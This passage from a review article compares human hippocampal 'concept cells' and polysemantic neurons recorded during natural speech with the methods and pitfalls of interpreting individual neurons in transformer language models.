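If the cell responds to any picture, there is a 77% chance (30 divided by 39) that it responds to exactly one. It then looks perfectly selective, even though it also responds to 49 other concepts that the session didn't include. To have a 95% chance of finding a second concept, researchers would need to show about 600 more pictures, which would take three hours at the usual pace.

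Waydo and colleagues estimated the true percentage of things that a cell responds to, using 1,425 units in 11 patients. They assumed that this percentage is the same for all cells and calculated which values best fit the number of responses in each session. The mean estimate was 0.54%, and they consider 0.2% to 1% the most likely range. At 0.54%, in a person who recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, around five million would respond to a typical object. Rey's 2014 review gives this estimate as under a million, but even 0.23%, the lower value that Waydo and colleagues consider, implies more than two million.

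The same data make strict one-concept cells unlikely. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each cell responded to one concept out of 10,000, researchers would expect to find about 0.37 responsive units per session (42 × 88 / 10,000). They found 7.9. One-concept cells could produce that number only if the region represented about 470 concepts. Waydo and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that the cells keep track of a few hundred recent or familiar things rather than everything the patient knows. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of them.

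Their model fits the data only roughly. With a share of 0.54%, it predicts about 16 responsive units per session, each responding to an average of 1.3 pictures. The real sessions had half as many responsive units, and those responded to at least two pictures each on average. Cells probably differ in selectivity much more than the model allows, and some may not respond to pictures at all. Waydo and colleagues also regard 0.54% as an upper limit, because the wires miss silent cells and the pictures showed familiar things.

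The code is still very sparse. For a cell that is either on or off, a in the selectivity formula equals the share of inputs that activate it. Waydo and colleagues contrast their estimate of 0.54% with about 33% in a monkey's temporal visual cortex. That exaggerates the difference, because the monkey average covers only responsive cells. Rolls describes at least ten silent cells for every responsive one, and counting them would lower the monkey figure to about 3% or less.

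Concepts that share cells at this rate are easy to tell apart. One active cell narrows 10,000 concepts to 50. If a second active cell responds to an unrelated set of 50, the two sets will share only about 0.25 wrong candidates on average, and a third cell almost always rules out any that remain. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues similarly argued that a few cells could reliably identify a person, but they rejected the idea of cells that respond to only one thing.

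### Cells that respond to associated people

The concepts that a cell responds to are not a random selection, although the calculation assumed they were. Eight of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 experiment responded to two people or things, and seven of the 35 responsive units in the 2020 experiment responded to more than one person. The pairs often have an obvious connection. One cell responded to Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, who starred together in *Friends*, and another to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. The 2005 count is less certain, because six of the eight were multi-units and may have combined cells that respond to different things.

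In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) review an experiment in which patients learned to associate pairs of previously unrelated things. Cells that had responded to one member of a pair began to respond to the other. In about half of the cases, the new response began as early as the original one, which suggests that the cell itself had changed what it responded to, instead of the second picture simply reminding the patient of the first.

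Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024) recorded hippocampal cells while patients read sentences. They found that cells selective for a particular noun became active again when the patients read a later pronoun that referred to it.

When a cell responds to two associated people, it often responds about equally to both. Rey and colleagues compared pairs of pictures of different people that had activated the same cell, and found that the strength of the cell's response differed significantly in only 14% of pairs. The firing of such a cell therefore doesn't show which of the two people the patient is looking at.

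It is hard to say whether these cells are monosemantic. A cell that responds to Skywalker and Yoda might represent a single concept, Jedi knights. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. They see this as evidence that the cell encodes a personal association rather than a category. But Mr. T and Lundgren both played boxers who fight Stallone's character, so the category "Rocky's opponents" would also fit. With so few pictures per cell, several descriptions usually fit.

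Hippocampal cells with related preferences don't seem to cluster. Neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things, as the cells for Aniston and Bryant did, so the hippocampus has nothing like the "gnostic fields" that Konorski expected. In this respect it resembles an MLP layer, where a neuron's position has no meaning. In the parahippocampal cortex, however, responses to scenes do cluster in space.

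### The same person in different stories

To remember an event, the brain has to represent both who was there and which occasion it was. In rats and monkeys, hippocampal cells often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change, which could keep memories of different occasions separate. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether human cells do the same.

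Nine patients learned four short stories, two about each of two people who had triggered responses during screening. In one story, the patient meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and in another the patient meets him in a different setting. In a few sessions, the stories instead shared a place and had different people in it. Of 737 units, 33 responded more strongly to one person or place than to the other, and only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories. The researchers could record 22 of the 33 while patients retold the stories, and none responded differently depending on the story. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing either.

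The researchers also tested whether the responses in the two stories were statistically equivalent, a stricter standard than finding no difference, and at least 95% were. However, none of the 704 remaining units responded differently to the stories at the 1% significance level. Chance alone should produce about seven such results, which suggests that the main test was not very sensitive. Four stories are also very few if each event activates a tiny share of cells.

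Other recordings do show cells tied to particular events, as Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023) reported in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*. Urgolites, Wixted and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus*, found signs of such cells in a memory test for words. The 34 patients in that study saw a long series of words, each shown twice, and judged whether each word was new or repeated. A cell that responds to a word's meaning should respond both times, while a cell that stores the memory of having just seen the word should respond only the second time.

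If very few cells store each memory, remembering it will hardly change average activity. Urgolites and colleagues therefore looked for a small number of extreme responses. In the hippocampus, repeated words produced more of these than new words did. The difference disappeared when they removed the highest 0.25% of the spike counts for both kinds of word. They found no such difference in the amygdala or in two frontal areas.

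The top 0.25% consisted of 186 extreme responses from 112 cells, so these cells each reacted strongly to an average of only 1.66 repeated words. This low average is weaker evidence of selectivity than it appears, because it partly results from the cutoff. Each word was also repeated only once, so nobody could check whether a particular cell would respond to it again. The evidence for a sparse code comes from comparing responses to repeated and new words across the whole sample.

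The two groups disagree about what concept cells do. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe them as building blocks of memories for events, which link a person to a place or to another person. Urgolites and colleagues think the cells represent general knowledge, since they respond to their concept whether or not the patient has just seen it. The story experiment fits either view, because a cell that responds to Jackie Chan in every story could be part of many separate memories or part of knowing who he is.

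### Meaning or appearance

A rival account holds that some of these cells respond to a face's appearance rather than the person's identity. Researchers can arrange faces in a "feature space", where similar-looking faces lie close together. A "feature neuron" responds to faces in one region of that space. If most photographs of Aniston fall in that region, the neuron responds to most photographs of her, but it should also respond to strangers who resemble her.

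Arruda and Quian Quiroga raise several objections to the recordings behind this account. The researchers showed each picture only once and counted a response at two standard deviations above baseline. If resting activity followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of pictures, or 11 or 12 out of 500, would pass that threshold by chance. At the 2005 experiment's threshold of five standard deviations, about 3 in 10 million would pass. The regions in feature space also have convoluted shapes, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. Cells that responded to a single identity took 438 milliseconds, which Arruda and Quian Quiroga consider too late for visual perception. Faces that lie close together in feature space may also belong to people whom the patient associates with each other for other reasons.

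Defenders of feature neurons can answer some of these objections. Chance responses should scatter across the feature space, so a lenient threshold alone wouldn't make them cluster in one region. The timing of the responses is also inconclusive. Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, recorded electrical activity at 5,143 sites in 20 patients who looked at 500 pictures of objects. In the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, information about appearance emerged after 70 milliseconds but peaked only at 350, so a cell that responds at 438 milliseconds could still depend on that information.

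Wang and colleagues also found some visual information in the medial temporal lobe, but the result depended on the method. When they compared patterns of similarity between pictures, they found clear evidence of information about meaning there, but not about appearance. When they fitted a linear model to each site, 18% of the visually responsive sites reflected appearance and 13% reflected meaning. These results make feature neurons more plausible but don't show that they exist, because each site combines the activity of many cells.

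The best evidence that these cells respond to meaning comes from cases that separate meaning from appearance. For example, a person's written name looks nothing like their face. One patient in the 2005 experiment mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a multi-unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". *Single-Cell Responses to Face Adaptation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* reports an experiment with blends of two familiar faces. The researchers biased which person the patients saw in the same ambiguous image, and the cells' firing closely followed whom the patients recognised.

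In the sleep experiment, 228 of the 314 units that responded to one picture did not respond to its written name. The feature account could be right about many of those units even if it is wrong about concept cells. Researchers could test this by showing each cell pictures of strangers who resemble the person it responds to and of that person's associates who don't, repeating each picture many times.

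### Are concept cells peculiar to humans?

According to Rey's 2014 review, no cells recorded in other animals have matched the visual invariance of those in the human medial temporal lobe. The closest match is a group of cells in a monkey's temporal cortex that respond to particular individuals from any angle. Booth and Rolls (1998) found something similar for objects. They left ten plastic objects in monkeys' home cages, then recorded how cells responded to four views of each. Most visual cells responded to only some of the views, but a small subset responded to every view of one or more objects. The monkeys had not been trained to tell the objects apart, so some invariance across views evidently develops from ordinary experience.

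Monkeys can't read, so the hardest human test, which uses written names, can't be repeated with them. Tyree, Metke and Miller (2023) made a fairer comparison by using faces and voices with marmosets, and found cells in the hippocampus that represented familiar individuals across both. The claim that only humans have such cells therefore looks too strong, although only those who can read could have cells that respond to written names.

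The 2025 story experiment led to a different claim about human uniqueness, that human cells ignore context while those of other species don't. This contrast comes from very different experiments, in which rats typically run through different enclosures, whereas the patients lay in bed and learned short stories. Human cells can also change what they respond to when the task changes more drastically. Donoghue (2023) compared the same cells in a working-memory task and a navigation task. Many kept the same kind of response, but a significant number responded to particular stimuli in the first task and to an item's position in a sequence in the second.

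## Recordings of human cells during natural speech

A session with 100 pictures reveals little about what else a concept cell responds to. Stories and conversations contain thousands of words, so they allow a broader test, but the results conflict. Some teams have found cells that respond most strongly to one kind of meaning or one grammatical role, while a group at Baylor College of Medicine has found cells that respond to many unrelated words.

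### Predicting spikes from words

Researchers first transcribe the speech, mark when each word begins and count a cell's spikes in a short window around that moment. Many words occur only once or twice, which is too few times to average out random variation in firing. Researchers therefore describe each word by a vector from a language model, where words with similar meanings have similar vectors, and look for a relationship between the vectors and the spikes. In its simplest form, the relationship is

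predicted firing = w · v + b

Here v is the word's vector, and the researchers choose w and b to fit the cell. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "carrot" at (0.9, 0.1) and "horse" at (0.2, 0.8). If w = (4, −1) and b = 1, the formula gives 4.5 spikes per second for "carrot" and 1 for "horse". The researchers then test the formula on held-out words, which they didn't use to choose w and b. For "cake", at (0.8, 0), it predicts 4.2. If these predictions are more accurate than always guessing the cell's average rate, the cell's firing is related to something in the vectors. An MLP neuron computes the same kind of weighted sum before its nonlinearity, but here the sum only describes a cell's responses and may be unrelated to how the cell produces them.

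The choice of vector matters because older models such as Word2Vec give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a story about rivers as in one about money. In transformers such as BERT and GPT-2, a word's vector also depends on the surrounding words.

Held-out words can be a poor test if researchers pick them at random from the same recording, as an independent reviewer of one Baylor experiment points out in *Open reviews* (2026). Suppose a story spends two minutes in a kitchen, and a cell fires faster during those minutes because the patient is getting restless. The model learns that kitchen words go with fast firing, and then correctly predicts the held-out kitchen words from the same two minutes. Holding out a continuous stretch of speech, or a whole story, makes this much less likely.

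### Prefrontal cells that prefer one kind of meaning

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, recorded 287 cells in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 patients who were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. The team recorded cells without selecting them for their responses, unlike researchers who screen for concept cells. Each patient heard about 130 sentences in random order. An algorithm used word vectors to sort the words into nine groups: actions, states, objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relationships in space and time. For each cell, the researchers compared firing in response to the words in each group with firing in response to all the other words, measured 100 to 500 milliseconds after each word began.

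Forty-eight cells (17%) were selective for at least one group. In the larger set of patients, 16 of the 19 selective cells were selective for only one. Their average selectivity index was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means that a cell responds to only one group. A cell that prefers food words therefore still responds to many other words, and food is a much broader category than a single person such as Jennifer Aniston.

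A decoder that used all 48 selective cells identified a word's group 36% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Slow changes in firing probably don't explain this result, because decoders trained on the sentences also worked on separate stories, with 28% accuracy from only nine cells. Random samples of cells from the whole population did about as well as the selective ones, so the information was not confined to cells that passed the selectivity test.

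Context strongly affected the responses. When patients heard the same words in a scrambled order, the average selectivity index of nine cells dropped from 0.34 to 0.19, although overall firing stayed about the same. Cells also distinguished "sun" from "son" better than "son" from "dad", which suggests that they responded to meaning more than to sound. But the decoder identified 26% of the words that were easiest to predict from the sentence and only 10% of the hardest, and the latter was no better than guessing. Some of the activity may therefore reflect what the listener expects to hear rather than the word itself.

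### Grammar in free conversation

In a later experiment, described in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal lobes of eight epilepsy patients as they spoke in unscripted conversations. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, reports totals of 579 neurons and 10,460 spoken words in 1,895 sentences. Software labelled each word's part of speech, grammatical relationship to other words and depth in the sentence. In "the man who lives next door sings", for example, "door" is deeper than "sings" because it belongs to a clause inside a longer phrase.

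About 9% of the neurons responded preferentially to a part of speech, such as nouns or verbs. About 16% tracked depth, and 10% tracked relationships such as whether a word was a subject or direct object. Most of the cells that responded to language reflected either grammar or meaning, and only about 2% of all the neurons reflected both. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes this pattern as a division of labour.

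A real division of labour between grammar and meaning requires less overlap than chance would produce. If 20% of neurons tracked grammar and 10% independently tracked meaning, 2% would track both by chance. The test for each property also has a threshold, so a neuron that strongly reflects grammar and weakly reflects meaning can look like a pure grammar cell. Even so, Sares, in *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain*, concludes that single neurons can code some high-level features of language. Cai and colleagues themselves emphasise that the neurons encode information in combination.

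Dolan reports that the activity peaked about one second before a patient spoke, while MGRI's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*, a summary from the hospital's research institute, describes signals emerging up to one second before. People say two or three words per second, so a speaker is still saying earlier words at that point. Since words such as "the" often come shortly before a noun, a cell that responds to "the" could seem to anticipate nouns. Cai and colleagues checked for a related problem by giving their language models randomly swapped sentences or meaningless substitute words, and the models failed to predict the firing. This makes it likely that the real context mattered, but it doesn't fully separate planning the next word from saying the current one.

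The grammar cells were scattered across both hemispheres, with stronger responses on the left. A neuron often responded most strongly to a different feature from the one that dominated the combined electrical activity of the surrounding tissue. If these neurons are specialised for different jobs, they aren't grouped into neat patches by job, just as neighbouring hippocampal cells can respond to unrelated people.

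### A shared pattern across hippocampal cells

The Baylor group records mainly in the hippocampus. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of neurons there while patients listened to stories. They found that single cells responded to words from several unrelated categories. They then examined the population geometry, the pattern of distances between a group of neurons' responses to different inputs. If "cat" and "dog" produce similar activity across the neurons and "galaxy" produces quite different activity, the distances between the responses resemble the distances between the words' meanings.

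Franch and colleagues found that words with similar vectors tended to produce similar neural activity when the vectors came from BERT, which takes context into account. With Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector, words with similar vectors tended to produce *less* similar activity. Jamali and colleagues had also used fixed vectors but found a weak positive relationship in the prefrontal cortex, with correlations of about 0.2 between differences in firing and distances in meaning. The disagreement may be due to the brain region or the method. Even with BERT, the neurons separated very similar words more than their meanings would suggest. Franch and colleagues think this helps the brain avoid confusing them.

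The group also recorded neurons in four patients who had learned English and Spanish by about the age of five and used both daily. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026), by the experiment's lead author, describes how the patients listened to stories, read phrases aloud and held conversations in both languages. Usually a handful of neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation. Most neurons responded best to different kinds of words in each language, but the distances between words were similar in both.

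Rotating the pattern of activity can produce this combination. Here are invented responses for two neurons, measured relative to each neuron's average rate.

| Concept | English: neuron 1, neuron 2 | Spanish: neuron 1, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Cat | 3, 2 | −2, 3 |
| Galaxy | −2, 0 | 0, −2 |

Neuron 1 fires most for dogs and cats in English, but for galaxies in Spanish. If each pair of numbers marks a point on a plane, though, dog and cat are 1 apart in both languages, and cat and galaxy are 5.4 apart in both. The Spanish points are the English ones turned by 90 degrees. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the paper on the experiment, suggests that the different directions help keep the languages from interfering with each other.

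Yan argues that the cells with matching responses are far too rare to account for most translation, but the percentage alone doesn't show this. If the medial temporal lobe has about a billion neurons, 5% of them is 50 million. Concept cells are also rare in any recording, so a handful per hundred is roughly what one might expect if they responded to both languages. The experiment does show that a shared population geometry can exist without stable preferences in most single cells, though Yan warns that the evidence comes from only four people and two related languages.

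Other Baylor experiments extend this account to grammar and context. Belanger, Franch and colleagues (2025) found that changing a word's grammatical case, such as from subject to object, shifts the activity of the hippocampal population in a consistent direction. Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, found that the response to a word resembles a weighted sum of the vectors for that word and its modifiers. For example, the response to "bank" in "river bank" would include a contribution from "river". Words with larger weights in the brain also tended to have larger attention weights in a language model.

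Leftover activity from "river" would produce a similar sum even if the brain did not combine the meanings. The reviewer in *Open reviews* finds the link to attention weights more interesting for this reason, but asks for stricter controls for similarity between nearby words and notes that some of the effects are small. Language models often attend strongly to nearby words, so word distance alone might explain part of that link too.

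### Cells that respond to unrelated words

The most direct evidence that human cells can be polysemantic comes from *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026). The team recorded 498 hippocampal neurons while fifteen patients listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a storytelling programme. Together, the stories lasted 47 minutes and contained 7,346 words. Yan and Hayden analysed only the nouns, representing each with 100 numbers condensed from its GPT-2 vector.

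The researchers first used an algorithm to look for modules, which are patterns of activity across the whole population of cells, and found 13. For each module, they compared the distances in meaning between the highest-scoring words with those in random sets of words. The words were closer together than chance in one module, about as far apart as random words in eight, and further apart in four. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect fewer than one of 13 modules to pass by chance, so four is notable. This analysis used word vectors from another model, fastText, so it doesn't depend entirely on GPT-2.

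Single neurons showed the same tendency. Yan and Hayden found that the 10 to 100 nouns a neuron preferred most were often more dispersed in meaning than random nouns. A concept cell for Christmas might respond to "reindeer" and "candy cane", which are close in meaning even though one is an animal and the other a sweet. The neurons in this experiment seemed to combine words that lacked even that connection.

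They were also much less selective than concept cells. Their lifetime sparseness, S, averaged 0.369, close to the figure of about 0.36 from raw firing rates in monkey temporal cortex, though the inputs were completely different. Their normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for a cell that fires for only one word to 1 for a cell that fires equally for all words, averaged 0.91. A cell that fired equally for about 540 words out of 1,000 and never for the rest would get that score.

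The average S is difficult to interpret because random variation in firing also raises it. A neuron that fires at random, four times per second on average whatever the word, produces an average of 1.6 spikes in a 400-millisecond window, and the mean of the squared counts is 4.16. That gives an a of 0.62 and an S of 0.38, even though the neuron has no preferences. If Yan and Hayden calculated S from single spike counts, many of their neurons could be even less selective than their scores indicate. Averaging over repetitions or using predicted firing rates would reduce this problem. The scores also varied widely between neurons, with a standard deviation of 0.305, so the sample probably included some highly selective cells.

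### The comparison with simulated concept cells

Yan and Hayden checked their methods on simulated concept cells, each of which responded to between 0.2% and 1% of inputs, a much smaller share than for the real cells. The simulated cells' population geometry showed almost no relationship to GPT-2's, whereas the real neurons' geometry matched it more closely as the researchers included more cells. This control shows that the analysis does not make every set of cells look broadly tuned.

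The simulation is less convincing as a model of real concept cells, which often respond to several associated people. A population of real concept cells would respond similarly to the stars of *Friends*, for example, so it would show at least some geometry of meaning. The simulation followed the method of Waydo and colleagues and assigned concepts to each cell at random, so related concepts were no more likely to share cells than unrelated ones.

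The real neurons also conveyed more information per word than the simulated ones, which Yan and Hayden take as evidence that their broad responses are not just noise. But a cell that fires for 0.5% of words is almost always silent, so even if it never makes a mistake, it supplies at most 0.045 bits per word on average, compared with 1 bit for a cell that reliably fires for half of all words. Broad cells should therefore easily convey more information per word, and it matters more whether their preferences would be the same if the patient heard the stories again.

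### Predicted responses and the vectors behind them

Yan and Hayden mapped each neuron's preferences by predicting its response to 50,000 nouns. The stories contained only 7,346 words, including repeats and words that aren't nouns, so the patient never heard at least 85% of the nouns on the map. Each neuron's map had several separate peaks, spread over unrelated areas of meaning. The peaks were more evenly spaced than expected by chance, but they didn't form the hexagonal pattern of grid cells, which fire at regular intervals as an animal moves through a space.

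A linear model can't represent several separate peaks, because its prediction rises steadily in one direction through the space of vectors. Yan and Hayden found separate peaks by flattening that space into a two-dimensional map, but such peaks can appear on a map even when a neuron responds to a single property. A neuron that responds to large things, for example, would have three distant peaks at "whale", "cathedral" and "mountain" on a map arranged by topic. Yan and Hayden measured the spacing of the peaks in the original space, but those measurements don't show whether a neuron has several preferences or one that runs across topics.

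The simulated concept cells produced narrow peaks, so the method doesn't make every cell look polysemantic. Noise could still make real cells look that way, because if the fitted direction is partly random, the nouns at its far end will come from many topics. Yan and Hayden got the same results when they repeated the analysis with a method that favours sparse solutions, which makes it less likely that their choice of regression created the broad responses. However, the sparse method wouldn't correct for a shared property they hadn't considered.

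Sound is one candidate for such a property. In *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus*, Puffay, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied ten patients who listened to six podcasts. Some hippocampal neurons mainly tracked the loudness of the speech, and others mainly tracked linguistic features. Words spoken loudly needn't have related meanings, so a neuron that responds to them could look polysemantic if the word vectors contain some information about pronunciation.

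Word vectors also miss personal associations. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a hippocampal cell that responded to the inside and outside of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!* The vectors for "actor" and "aeroplane" might be far apart, even though a fan of the film would connect the two. Individual memories could therefore make some neurons look polysemantic when measured with word vectors, even though they are monosemantic for the patient. This probably can't explain all of the dispersed responses, since nothing suggests that personal associations should usually be *more* distant in meaning than random pairs.

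### From polysemantic cells to superposition

Yan and Hayden see their results as support for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. They argue that people can talk about a vast number of things but mention only a few at a time, so unrelated concepts can share neurons with little interference, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Superposition would also explain why a neuron's preferred words are unusually far apart, since distant words seldom occur together and a listener could use context to distinguish them.

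Finding polysemantic cells doesn't establish that the hippocampus has fewer neurons than features to represent. With a billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe and 30,000 familiar concepts, there would be about 33,000 neurons per concept. Features could still outnumber neurons if the brain also represents every memory, situation and combination of ideas separately. To test for superposition, researchers would need to estimate the number of features and how many independent patterns the neurons can produce.

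Mixed selectivity could produce the same responses without any shortage, and Yan and Hayden found evidence for it when they compared three models of each neuron's firing. The first used only the current word, the second added the effect of the preceding words, and the third let the preceding words change how the neuron responded to the current one. The third model was best for almost every length of context, and about a quarter of all the neurons appeared to respond to meaning only in that model.

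Interference would be better evidence of superposition. Suppose the words "anchor" and "wedding" activate many of the same neurons. If the brain uses superposition, hearing both words close together should make the activity harder to decode than hearing two words that share few neurons. Recordings of natural speech contain many such pairs, so researchers could look for this effect without recording new patients.

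### Do preferences change between stories?

Yan and Hayden estimated each neuron's preferences separately for every story. In all 15 patients, the preferences differed more between stories than between random halves of the same story. By contrast, the units that Rey and colleagues recorded almost never responded differently to the same person in two short stories.

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because "context" means something different in each. Rey and colleagues showed the same picture of a person 10 to 15 times in two settings. In the podcasts, the words changed from story to story, so models of different stories were fitted to different nouns. The models can therefore give different preferences for a neuron even if it responds to each word in the same way every time. Random halves of one story also share a topic, a speaker and any slow change in firing,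 which makes the results from the two halves look more alike. Yan and Hayden found that preferences did not differ more between stories that were further apart in time, but this rules out only a gradual drift over the whole session.

The population geometry was more stable. For nouns that occurred in two stories, the distances between responses in one story correlated with those in the other at an average of 0.21, compared with almost zero for mismatched words. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so "preserved" is a strong word for it, although noise in the recordings would lower the correlation even if the geometry were identical in both stories.

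Some hippocampal cells may specialise in context while others ignore it. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, 2026) recorded 3,109 neurons while patients compared pictures according to different questions. They found 597 neurons whose firing depended on the picture and 200 whose firing depended on the question, and concluded that the brain combines the two through the coordinated activity of separate groups of neurons. An experiment that averages over all neurons would find effects of context even if context never changed the firing of the concept cells among them.

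### Why the findings differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect.

| Experiment | Region | Task | What the analysis looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rey and colleagues | Hippocampus and amygdala | Seeing and retelling stories about selected people | A strong response to one person or place |
| Jamali and colleagues | Left prefrontal cortex | Listening to sentences | A preference for one of nine kinds of meaning |
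| Cai and colleagues | Frontal and temporal lobes | Speaking freely | A preference for a grammatical or semantic property |
| Yan and Hayden | Hippocampus | Listening to long stories | The spread of preferred nouns in a space of meanings |

Brain region can't explain the whole conflict, because both concept cells and polysemantic cells have been found in the hippocampus. It could explain more of the contrast between Baylor's results and those of Cai and colleagues, who recorded in the cortex. Whether the patient is speaking or listening may also matter. *Mirror manifolds* reports that in hippocampal recordings from live conversations, the neurons' codes for spoken and heard words overlapped only partly. Information about meaning was strongest around the time a patient said a word and just after the patient heard one. Cai and colleagues found much earlier signals in the cortex, which suggests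 that the two areas contribute at different stages.

The stimuli probably have a larger effect. A podcast told by a stranger may never mention the people and places that matter most to a patient. Even if it does, Waydo's estimate implies that only about three of 498 cells would respond to any one concept, and the storyteller might name it only once. A concept cell would then fire a few extra spikes in 47 minutes and look like an uninformative neuron. In picture experiments, by contrast, researchers would classify a cell that fires slightly faster for hundreds of unrelated words as unresponsive, because it would never pass a threshold of five standard deviations above its resting rate.

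The same cell can also look specialised or unspecialised depending on the analysis. Suppose a neuron fires before every noun. Cai and colleagues would count it as specialised for a part of speech. Its preferred words would include "anchor", "wedding" and "sulphur", which are as unrelated in meaning as the preferred words of Yan and Hayden's neurons. Similarly, a cell that prefers food words could pass Jamali and colleagues' test and still respond to many words outside that category. "Selective" and "distributed" can therefore both describe many of these cells, although neither describes a cell that fires for only one person.

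### A continuum of cells or a change of task

Yan and Hayden propose that concept cells and polysemantic cells lie on a continuum. In their view, isolated pictures favour dedicated neurons, whereas natural speech, in which thousands of concepts pass by quickly, favours polysemantic ones.

This could mean that cells differ in how selective they are, and each kind of experiment detects cells from a different part of that range. The wide spread in lifetime sparseness fits this explanation. It could also mean that a single cell becomes more or less selective depending on the task, a much stronger claim, but Rey and colleagues provide some evidence against it. Of their 33 responsive units, 31 also responded to the same person or place when patients looked at pictures. Of the 22 units they could record while patients retold the stories aloud from memory, 16 kept a significant preference. However,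 the stories involved only a few selected people and places, so these units might also have responded to hundreds of words that weren't in them.

Testing the same cells with both pictures and long stories would decide between the two readings. Researchers could find a cell that responds to Jackie Chan in a screening session, then play stories that mention him many times among thousands of other words. They could then show pictures of the things whose names made the cell fire, and replay the stories to check that the responses repeat. If selectivity varies between cells, the Jackie Chan cell should respond to his name and almost nothing else, while other cells in the same patient respond broadly. If selectivity varies with the task, the Jackie Chan cell should respond reliably to unrelated words in the stories, but not to pictures of what those words name.

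## Observing single neurons in transformers

Researchers who study transformers avoid the main limits of hospital recordings because they can record every neuron at once, on as much text as they like, and can repeat any input exactly. But nobody can look through a neuron's activations on millions of tokens, so researchers inspect a small sample, and the choice of sample can still make a neuron look more specialised than it is.

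### How researchers read a neuron

Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record a neuron's activation at every token, and collect the 10 or 20 passages where it was highest. A person or another language model then describes what the passages have in common. Dravid and colleagues, for example, asked a language model to summarise a neuron's top 20 passages in fewer than ten words.

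The description is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new inputs. Dravid and colleagues ran such a test on a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images, out of 50,000, that activated a neuron most strongly, then asked it to pick which of ten new images would also activate the neuron. Five of the ten were the next strongest, and the other five were chosen at random from the half of the images that activated the neuron least. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

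The test's five activating images ranked 21st to 25th out of 50,000, so a description could pass while missing everything the neuron responds to more weakly. A description that lists two unrelated things could also pass, so a good score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic.

In another, more demanding experiment, they chose two neurons in the same layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B that both seemed to respond to JavaScript, judging by the 20 passages that activated each one most. They then tested the neurons on a separate collection of code in six programming languages, about 6% of it JavaScript. For each neuron, they selected the functions with the highest average activation until they had as much code as there was JavaScript in the collection. The code selected using one neuron was almost entirely JavaScript, with an accuracy score of 0.98 out of 1. The other neuron scored 0.09,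 barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection, because it responded to web programming more broadly, including a lot of PHP.

### How a mixed neuron can look pure

If a neuron responds equally strongly to recipes and legal contracts, but recipes are nine times as common in the text, each top example has a 90% chance of being a recipe.

| Top examples inspected | Chance that all are recipes |
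|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

If the neuron responds slightly more strongly to recipes, even 50 examples may not include a contract. As Dravid and colleagues increased the number of images they gave GPT-5.4 from 2 to 50, it classified fewer neurons as monosemantic.

The choice of text matters as much as the number of examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron whose top examples from the question site Quora all asked about the meaning of a song. Its top examples from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have described the neuron neatly but wrongly. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

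The researchers also checked how easily people see patterns where there are none. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, each of which mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions.

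Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. Within a dataset, the sentences furthest along any one direction are likely to be close neighbours, so they share a topic.

The "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 coordinates of BERT's output vector, not MLP neurons. There is little reason to expect individual coordinates of that vector to mean anything, so we can't use the result to estimate how many MLP neurons are misleading in this way. It does show that a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence on its own.

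Even with perfect sampling, researchers would have to decide what counts as one concept. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the concept is "mammal" and polysemantic if the concepts are species. The same problem arises with the cell that responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda.

### Early discoveries

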